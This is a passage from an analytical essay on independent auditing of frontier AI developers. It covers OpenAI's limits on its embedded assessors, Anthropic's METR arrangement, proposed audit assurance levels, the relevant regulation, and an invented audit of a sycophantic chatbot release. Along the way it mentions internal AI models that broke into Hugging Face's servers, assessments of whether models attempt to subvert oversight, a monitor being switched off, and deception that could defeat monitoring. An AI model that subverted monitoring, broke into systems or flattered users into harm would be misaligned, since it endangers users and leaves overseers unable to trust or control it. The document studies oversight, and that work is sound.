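The pilot also lasts only six weeks, including Christmas and New Year. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Readers could learn from that list even if the assessment finds little. For example, if OpenAI refused nearly every request for monitoring records, readers would know to investigate its monitoring next.

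OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It doesn't pay Transluce, so Transluce has no fee to lose by criticising it. But the two organisations plan a larger assessment in early 2027, after the pilot, and have not settled the details. If Transluce wants to be invited back, it has some reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to.

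### What happens to something an employee says

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI wants Apollo's assessors to know that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend because it was slowing down a training run. This hypothetical resembles what two employees reportedly told executives before the Hugging Face incident.

An employee with something to tell the assessors can go to them directly only if OpenAI has approved her in advance. NPR reports that if other employees approach the assessors, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Apollo can also ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. In either case, OpenAI learns that she has something to say before Apollo hears what it is. She might well decide to keep quiet, because six weeks before OpenAI announced the programme, it fired three safety researchers in a dispute that involved their contacts with outsiders.

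If she does talk, Apollo still can't publish what she said on her word alone. Either OpenAI must formally state that the information is true, which it calls attestation, or Apollo must establish the fact independently, perhaps by finding a two-day gap in the monitoring records. In the second case her remark serves as a tip, which auditors in any field rely on, but Apollo can follow it up only if it is allowed to read the relevant records.

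If Apollo can't find the gap, it has to ask OpenAI to attest that the monitor was off. Her managers can then probably guess who mentioned it, since few people would have known. Apollo may publish the fact if OpenAI agrees; otherwise, it may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. After a refusal, a reader might learn that Apollo couldn't conclude that the monitors covered the whole run, but not that somebody had switched one off.

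A finding that gets this far still goes to OpenAI before publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo may tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. It calls this right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the agreement.

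There are decent arguments for attestation. Employees can be wrong or repeat what others have told them, as Ilya Sutskever did in his memo to OpenAI's board. Someone has to check the facts before a company makes a formal statement, and the company can't easily disown it later. A false statement about catastrophic risks might also violate California's SB 53.

But an attestation shows only that the company vouches for a claim. Anthropic's first answer to METR about its training in 2025 was apparently sincere but wrong, and it would have been just as wrong in a formal attestation.

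The rule can also bias a report in the company's favour. Suppose employees tell Apollo ten things it can't confirm from records, six of them flattering to OpenAI and four not. If OpenAI attests only to the six, every employee statement in the report will be favourable. Apollo's right to disclose the four refusals is therefore essential, although readers would have to guess whether OpenAI refused because the statements were embarrassing or because it couldn't verify them either.

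Ethnographers usually publish what people tell them and withhold their names, as Souleles did with investors. Under OpenAI's terms, by contrast, the company can often work out who spoke, while the public may never learn what she said. So an employee with a complaint takes most of the risk of speaking to a researcher and gets less of the benefit.

### No access to Slack

Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to really be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the company's messaging system.

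This may be the most damaging of the limits. Messages record what people thought before they knew how a decision would turn out or that an assessor would ask. OpenAI's staff probably write in Slack much of what NASA's engineers wrote in the preflight reviews that Vaughan read. An auditor who wanted to know how seriously anyone took the testers' doubts about GPT-4o would probably look there first.

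OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, wrote that they would get "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". This fairly describes the terms OpenAI announced for Apollo, but it defends access to models and tools, while most of Von Arx's complaint is about access to people.

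Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented it as keeping a promise under an accord with the White House, without mentioning what Altman had said in September. OpenAI has not published a date or a condition for widening the programme, which weakens the possible defence that a pilot is supposed to start small.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

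Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo complained publicly that it was getting less access than it had expected. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the original terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

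Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, also quotes him as disappointed by an "attempt to influence decision making" while the two sides were still talking. Nightingale sided with Apollo in a memo, arguing that OpenAI was offering less access than it had announced, and too little for Apollo to assess the claims it was supposed to assess.

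The two accounts may be less contradictory than they seem. Chen spoke of *initial* access, and OpenAI's November list of material was for the first stage of Apollo's work. OpenAI may have meant to start with one part of one run and add more later, while Apollo may have understood that part to be all it would get. The November wording doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI promised "selected" models and "relevant" data without saying who would choose them. Anyone with the written agreement and the messages about scope could probably resolve this quickly.

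If Meinke is right about the scope, Apollo can't do most of its job. OpenAI wants it to assess four claims, each about something being absent or reliable: training did not reward subversion, strong tests don't provoke it, models have not attempted it in internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. As with system tests, one clear counterexample could refute any of the first three claims, but Apollo has to look nearly everywhere to support any of them.

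Suppose one of the ten parts of a model's training rewards concealment. An assessor who sees one part chosen at random will miss the problem nine times out of ten. If the company chooses the part, the odds depend on what the company already suspects. Training records can't show whether a finished model has misbehaved while OpenAI's staff were using it.

Apollo had a stake in making this complaint because it was negotiating for more. Most of the outside criticism also came from one small group, Nightingale. But Apollo risked its access by speaking, so its complaint probably had some basis. The episode is also the first evidence that the freedom to discuss the terms has practical value. Without that freedom, the public might have had to wait for Apollo's reports to learn that the two sides disagreed about what Apollo was assessing.

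According to Faisal, OpenAI has argued against government-led oversight, saying that officials lack the expertise and that the industry can stay safe by hosting groups like Apollo. A company that makes this argument needs its assessors to be able to say they saw enough.

### Good reasons for limits, and how far they go

Some limits would be sensible even at a company with nothing to hide. Charnock and colleagues point out that people who work on site come across sensitive information by accident as well as by request. An evaluator who reads about a new training method will still know about it if she moves to a competitor. OpenAI had particular reason to worry after the arrest of an engineer accused of bugging one of its meeting rooms.

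Charnock and colleagues would deal with this by vetting evaluators, supervising them, restricting what they take off the premises and making them wait before they join a rival. OpenAI's protocols include some of these measures, such as a secure on-site environment and cooling-off periods. They control what evaluators carry away without reducing what they can look at, so they hinder an assessment relatively little.

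Companies also worry that evaluators will find something that leads to a lawsuit or a scandal. OpenAI faces dozens of suits, and lawyers for the families could try to obtain an assessor's notes. This worry may be part of the reason for attestation, which stops a casual remark from becoming a published admission. Fear of lawsuits or scandal is a weaker excuse than security, because an assessment that could never embarrass the company would be of little use to anyone else. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on what happens if a court demands the material.

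Slack raises the hardest privacy questions. Its channels presumably contain legal advice, customers' problems, and messages in which employees discuss their health or complain about their managers. Few people would want six outsiders to read all of that. But OpenAI could open only the channels about the training run under review, or have an employee search for messages on a stated subject and log whatever she withheld. Charnock and colleagues include messaging channels among the things evaluators might reasonably use, and think a company that refuses a request should give the evaluator a specific reason.

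The same test is useful for the other terms. Protecting trade secrets justifies cutting the description of a model's architecture from a report, but not banning every result about every unreleased model. Protecting confidentiality justifies asking an assessor not to name an employee, but it is hard to see how it justifies requiring that the company hear about her before the assessor does.

### Nader's substitutes, inside the building

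Nader doubted that access to the powerful was harder to get than access to a village, and told researchers who couldn't observe people at work to use other methods. OpenAI's assessors can use several of those methods, and they also have far more physical access than earlier researchers had. Souleles asked a hundred firms to let him watch and none did, while Apollo was to have six people inside OpenAI for months.

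Access to internal documents is the biggest gain. Transluce has permission to read safety case documents and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and OpenAI promised Apollo records of how it had intervened in training. None of the ethnographers of finance whom Souleles discusses had an agreement giving them comparable access. However, OpenAI chooses the documents, and the most revealing records may be ones nobody thought of as documents, such as a chat between two engineers the night before a launch.

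Apollo can still conduct formal interviews within the approved list. Informal interviews are the most restricted. Anthropologists learn a lot from remarks over lunch, but an assessor who hears one at OpenAI has to treat it as something to confirm or attest, and she may have to stop the conversation if the wrong person joins. She can still do some participant observation, but much of what she hears can't go into her report until the company agrees to it.

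Public relations material is still available, and former employees can provide accounts like memoirs, within the limits of any agreements they signed. The three researchers OpenAI fired have already published their version of events.

Nader's last suggestion, that researchers record how the institution treats them, has worked best. Apollo and Transluce both secured the right to do this in their agreements. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's attitude to scrutiny comes from such records, including the list of approved contacts and the argument over one part of one model's training.

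Nader's comparison with villages holds up less well. Villagers may lie to anthropologists or refuse to see them, but they don't usually decide which of their neighbours the anthropologists may quote. OpenAI gave its assessors access but kept control over what information they could take out, a situation Nader's discussion of access hardly considers. Her claim was mostly about whether researchers could get in, and the assessors have done better at that than her critics might have predicted.

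### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic's arrangement, announced in October, comes closer to what both companies had promised. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six METR employees equipment and workspace in its offices. Сизов (2026) reports in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that their access to internal tools is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, so an engineer who knew that a monitor had been switched off would apparently be free to tell them.

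OpenAI has given up any veto over METR's reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, communications with lawyers and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was cut. Transluce's agreement, by contrast, lets OpenAI request the removal of any "non-public information", which covers nearly everything an embedded assessor would learn.

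Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Her point about repeatable tests applies to every programme of this kind, since outsiders cannot repeat METR's study.

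Better terms on paper may not produce fuller reports, judging by METR's heavily redacted study of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who trusts METR completely can't check whether she would agree with its interpretation.

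METR began that study in August, before the October arrangement. The narrower categories should prevent some cuts of this kind, but they may not prevent the most important ones. When Anthropic announced METR's team, it gave information about computing power and training as its examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. A study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving has to rely on both.

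## Auditing the whole company against a standard

OpenAI and Anthropic each negotiated with their assessors over which parts of the company to examine. Brundage and colleagues propose that audits cover the whole company. An auditor could still spend most of her time on one model, but she would have to state her assumptions about everything she hadn't examined. She would assess four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of AI, unintended behaviour, theft or sabotage of models and data, and harms that develop between people and AI systems, such as emotional dependence.

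### Judging a company by one part of it

The main argument for this approach is that an auditor who assesses one component correctly can still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A developer has many models at any time, including unfinished ones and special versions for particular customers, and the one an auditor sees may be the best-behaved. A careful, favourable audit of ChatGPT in June 2026 would have given readers no information about the internal models that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July.

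A company may also change its product after the audit without changing the model. If it relaxes a filter or gives the model access to e-mail, the earlier test results no longer describe the product.

Safe parts can combine into an unsafe whole. A chatbot may refuse to plan a burglary but answer ten innocent-looking questions, and a program can then assemble the answers into a plan. Conversely, good monitoring can make a model with worrying tendencies fairly safe to use, so an auditor who tests only the model may judge the company too harshly.

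Security is probably the clearest case. A company may protect its public service well but its stored models badly, and a thief who copies a model can run it without the filters the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have already had AI research stolen.

They want auditors to examine three things together: the models and the systems around them, the computing hardware, and the company's governance. Hardware is the least obvious, but training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, so an auditor who knows how that power was used may discover a project nobody mentioned. Suppose a company's chips could have done 100 units of work last month and its records account for 92. The other eight may be idle time, poor record-keeping or an undisclosed training run, and the auditor would have to find out which. This kind of accounting is still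 technically difficult.

The argument is convincing for risks that arise inside the company. But a verdict on the whole company can also mislead people, because a well-run developer can still sell a hiring tool that treats women unfairly.

### Four levels of assurance

Nobody can check everything, so Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state how much confidence it deserves. They define four AI Assurance Levels. The costs are their own very uncertain estimates:

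| Level | Time and cost | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system; a few internal records; formal statements by the company | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Feasible |
| 2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Partial access to models' internals; samples of test logs; records of decisions; interviews in several departments | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
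| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; all relevant staff; internal messages about safety | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

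The most important boundary is between levels 2 and 3. At the lower levels, an auditor can catch carelessness and honest mistakes, such as Anthropic's wrong answer to METR about its training, but she assumes that nobody is actively deceiving her. At level 3 she allows for ordinary concealment, and at level 4 she allows for almost any deception. Level 4 is meant for purposes such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China. It would involve hardware that can generate proof of what it has run, and auditors who destroy samples of that hardware to look for tampering.

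Brundage and colleagues say level 4 is infeasible today and level 3 is at least very difficult. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Judging by the announced terms, the newest arrangements fall between the first two levels. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for level 2, but the material OpenAI listed did not include records of how it decides to release a model. METR's October terms at Anthropic probably come closer to level 2, since METR's staff have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Neither assessor has a level 3 auditor's freedom to examine whatever it chooses.

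One weakness of the scale is that it combines how much of the company an auditor examines with how closely she examines it. Goodfire can study the inside of OpenAI's models during training, which is something like level 3 access to a model, but its assignment doesn't cover who approves a launch. Any single rating of that work would mislead some readers. Separate ratings for models, hardware and governance would be more accurate, though clumsier to use.

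### Auditors on the company's own staff

Gomez and colleagues argue for an internal audit function, which most listed companies and banks already have. Internal auditors answer to the board and check whether a company's governance, risk management and controls work. The chief audit executive, who leads them, proposes a plan based on the company's largest risks, and the board approves it.

An internal audit team avoids several of the problems that embedded assessors have had. It is there all year, its members already have to keep the company's secrets, and it is supposed to have unrestricted access to records. Many of its most useful questions would require little knowledge of AI. At Anthropic, a false murder tip sat for 72 days in the logs of the company's tests on live websites. An internal auditor could have asked beforehand who read those logs and how often.

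Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of about 110 days between major model releases, so a company that audited its release process once a year would launch about three models between audits. They therefore suggest checking models more often than governance. They also favour having a chief audit executive inside the company bring in outside specialists for work its own staff can't do.

The obvious objection is that internal auditors work for the company. Reporting to the board protects them from a hostile manager, but less so where a founder dominates the board, and several AI companies have powerful founders. The public may also never see the results. The paper sets out options and trade-offs but does not report a trial at an AI company, so the case for internal audit rests mostly on experience in other industries. Even so, a developer that can't check its own release process will probably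 have trouble helping an outsider check it.

### What the rules require

Four sets of rules bear on the largest American developers, and they require surprisingly little outside examination of the company itself.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and it gave the European Commission power to fine them from August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way. The Code generally expects signatories to have outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. The main provision about the company itself is commitment 8. Gomez and colleagues explain that it requires the developer to make someone responsible for assessing whether its processes for managing serious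 risks are adequate. The results go to the board or an equivalent body. The developer can choose either an employee or an outsider to do the assessment.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must cover matters that no test of a released model would reveal, including how the company secures unreleased models, manages risks from using models internally, and uses internal governance to ensure that staff carry out the framework. The developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require it to hire an auditor. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

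New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, so developers must publish a framework, but the act doesn't require an outside audit. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. That office could become important if it has the staff to check what companies tell it.

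Brundage and colleagues compared both state laws with their own four kinds of risk and found that neither law covers the class of harms that includes emotional dependence and self-harm, while the European Code covers it in part.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is the only one of the four that calls for an outside auditor of the company's controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. The company sets up controls to monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses them too, and a board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the accord.

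No company that signed the accord is required to keep its promise. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote a line from the accord that leaves room for legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps".

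The companies have since accepted some dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls and aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order is also odd, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards the auditor is supposed to apply. A good auditor could use that month to argue for stricter standards, but the company will decide.

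In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments, so she has an interest in strict rules about who may do them, but her criticism is fair. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls and agree on a narrow scope, and the favourable report would count as much as a thorough one.

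### Michael Power and the ritual audit

Even a legally binding version of the accord might achieve little if Michael Power is right about audits. Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, watched British governments extend auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he argued that much of this auditing had become ritual. An auditor usually can't judge the work itself, such as whether a surgeon operates well, so she checks whether the hospital has a system for judging it. The hospital then learns to produce the records she can check.

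Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. The paperwork may be kept separate from the work, so that one office satisfies the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. Or the audit may change the work itself, as people start doing whatever looks good in the records. Either way, the audit reassures the public more than it should. When a scandal follows, people usually demand more audits.

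The accord's structure leaves it open to this criticism, because only the first of its four layers deals directly with models. In the other three, people check controls or read one another's reports. AI companies already have paperwork that could become open to the same criticism, such as the model cards that one engineer interviewed by Widder was trying to automate.

Three corporate failures support different parts of Power's case. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, and Andersen had also done much of Enron's internal audit work. Brundage and colleagues conclude from Enron and Wirecard that auditors shouldn't get most of their revenue from a few large clients. That conclusion fits Enron only loosely,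 because its fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. But the fees mattered far more to the Houston partners who handled the account and whose careers depended on it, and a rule about a firm's total revenue would have missed that dependence.

Wirecard, a German payments company, failed in June 2020 when €1.9 billion it claimed to hold in Asian bank accounts turned out not to exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its financial statements for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee without confirming the balances directly with a bank in Singapore. EY blamed an elaborate fraud. The case shows the risk of relying on attestations. EY could have asked the bank, but an assessor inside an AI company often has no comparable outside party who can confirm what the company says.

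Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. American regulators had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees. Late in development, Boeing expanded a flight-control system that could push the nose down, and its technical pilots misled the officials who decided how much training airline pilots would need. The regulators therefore based their approval on an outdated description, so the case illustrates both the abstraction error and self-certification. It also shows how much an internal audit team would depend on a board willing to hear that a launch should be delayed.

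These three famous disasters show that an audit can satisfy everyone involved for years and still miss the main fact about a company. They can't show how often audits fail, because the frauds that auditors prevent are rarely written about. Reading more paperwork would probably not have helped at Wirecard, where somebody needed to check with the bank directly. The nearest equivalent for an AI auditor is to rerun some of the company's tests herself, which the proposal requires from level 2. System tests and developer audits therefore make each other more reliable, because a company can more easily tidy a record than fake a result that the auditor reproduces.

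### Who pays and who checks the auditors

Besides the disclosure of financial ties, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors wait before moving between auditing and industry, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient firm. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 in response to Enron and similar scandals.

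The best evidence for changing who pays auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. State law required many of them to have auditors measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. In an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues changed this system for randomly chosen factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and remeasured some of the pollution. Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors in the new system reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

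This is an encouraging answer to Power, since audits that had been close to a ritual became useful. But the researchers made several changes at once, so it is hard to tell how much the payment alone contributed. Measuring a chimney again is also much easier than checking whether a manager took a warning seriously.

A central fund would suit AI because only six companies signed the accord, and a specialist auditor paid by its clients would depend on a few of them. A body that collected a fee from every large developer and assigned the auditors could end that dependence. But it would not increase the number of people who understand how companies train frontier models, and many of those people have worked for a developer or hope to.

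### An invented audit of a release decision

The following company and all its figures are invented. Tarn runs a popular chatbot. In March it tests an update on a sample of users, and slightly more of them return the next day. Six of its 20 expert testers write that the new version agrees with them too readily. Tarn releases the update anyway. Within two weeks, users complain that the chatbot has encouraged them to quit jobs and stop taking medicine. Tarn withdraws the update, and its board hires an auditor. The case resembles OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, except that Tarn's auditor can see the company's records.

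She begins with the complaints and follows the decision up and down the company:

| Where she looks | Records | People | What she wants to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board and chief executive | Minutes, promises to investors | Directors, chief executive | Who set the date, and when? |
| Product department | Bonus plan, release form | Head of product, release manager | What did they gain by launching on time? |
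| Safety department | Release policy, messages from that week | Head of safety | Could she really have delayed it? |
| Testers | Original notes, with their edit history | All six who had doubts, and some who didn't | What did they think would happen to their warnings? |
| Outside raters | Instructions, pay rates | Contract workers who scored the model's answers | Did the instructions reward agreement? |
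| Support desk and users | Complaints, with private details removed | Support staff, users who agree to talk | What harm occurred, and who noticed first? |

Only the head of product signed the release form. The head of safety had formal power to delay the launch, but the messages show that she received a summary at nine on Wednesday evening, with the testers' doubts in an appendix, and had until nine the next morning to object. In January, before anyone had tested anything, the chief executive had promised the board the March date. So although the head of product formally made the decision, most of it had been settled by Wednesday night.

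The auditor then looks at incentives. Almost a third of the product head's bonus depends on the number of daily users, and none of it depends on whether Tarn has to withdraw a release. The product head also writes the safety head's annual review. Neither fact proves that anyone acted in bad faith. She then examines the previous 20 releases to see whether testers' doubts usually have any effect. Testers had recorded doubts about nine, and Tarn had delayed none of them. Four of those nine later needed urgent repairs, compared with one of the other 11. If the doubts were unrelated to later repairs, at least four of the five releases that needed them would fall among those nine about one time in ten. The result is suggestive, but she should not present it as proof that the testers can predict failures.

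She chooses her interviewees from the full staff list and talks to the testers before their managers, so that the managers' version doesn't shape her questions. She asks people what they remember before showing them any documents. Records of such disputes exist in real companies. Duball notes that The New York Times saw company e-mails for its report on the warnings at OpenAI.

Next the auditor needs a criterion. Tarn's release policy requires the head of safety to answer testers' concerns in writing before a launch. There is no written answer, so Tarn broke its own rule, and she can report this as a plain failure. If the policy had only required staff to "consider" the concerns, Tarn would probably have passed, because somebody attached them to the summary. SB 53 is of little help to her because, although it would hold Tarn to its published framework, that framework deals with catastrophes,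 and the harm from a flattering chatbot is unlikely to meet the law's definition of one.

The records and interviews conflict on one point. Tarn's tracking system shows the concerns as "resolved" at 10:10 on Wednesday night. The release manager, who made the entry, says one of the testers agreed to this by telephone. The tester denies it. An auditor who checked only the records would have accepted that the concerns were resolved.

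She gives more weight to what people wrote before they knew the launch would go wrong, but the entry was also written before then, so she can't simply prefer records to memories. She checks whether anyone has edited the entry, looks for a message that mentions the call, and asks each of them about the evidence separately. The telephone log shows a four-minute call at 9:50, so they evidently spoke, but the log doesn't record what they agreed. The other five testers had never withdrawn their concerns, and nobody claims to have asked them.

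She therefore reports that the entry was wrong for at least five of the six testers, and that the two accounts of the call differ. She does not need to decide who is lying, because the missing written answer is a failure under either account. If Tarn refused without good reason to show her the entry's edit history, she could count the refusal against the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend such adverse inferences, which financial auditors' standards already provide for.

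The board gets the full report. The public version should state that six testers had doubts, that Tarn's policy required a written answer and that nobody wrote one. It should also give the sequence of events, the history of the 20 releases and a list of anything Tarn refused to provide. It can identify senior managers by position, since they acted for the company, but it should leave out users' medical details and anything that would let colleagues recognise the tester who took the call. Tarn may correct factual errors and ask the auditor to remove the exact number of its daily users, but embarrassment is not a reason to remove the bonus plan. Six months later, the auditor should check whether anyone now answers the testers.

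### What Nader would add to the Tarn audit

A competent auditor could do much of this without knowing Laura Nader's work. But a conventional audit often starts from a list of controls and a sample of cases. An auditor who sampled five of Tarn's releases might find five signed forms and never speak to a tester. Nader would start from the harm, which leads the auditor to the support desk and to the people who followed the chatbot's advice. The methods that Brundage and colleagues list for their four levels cover the company's systems, records and staff, but don't include interviews with users, even at level 4.

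Her approach also has the auditor examine decisions made higher in the company, such as the January promise and the bonus plan, which might fall outside a review of the release process. It also lets the auditor question the criterion. At Tarn, an auditor could ask why the answer to every concern had always been to launch, even if each answer had been written down.

Nader's method has no standard for judging what it finds there. No standard sets how much of a manager's bonus may depend on user numbers, or how many of its testers' warnings a company may overrule before their work has no real effect. Two careful researchers could describe Tarn in the same way but disagree about whether it was negligent. The auditor should therefore report this material separately from her findings of failure, as a description for the board and the public to judge. The board could then bar anyone whose bonus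 depends on user numbers from approving a release, and next year's auditor could check whether the company had followed that rule.
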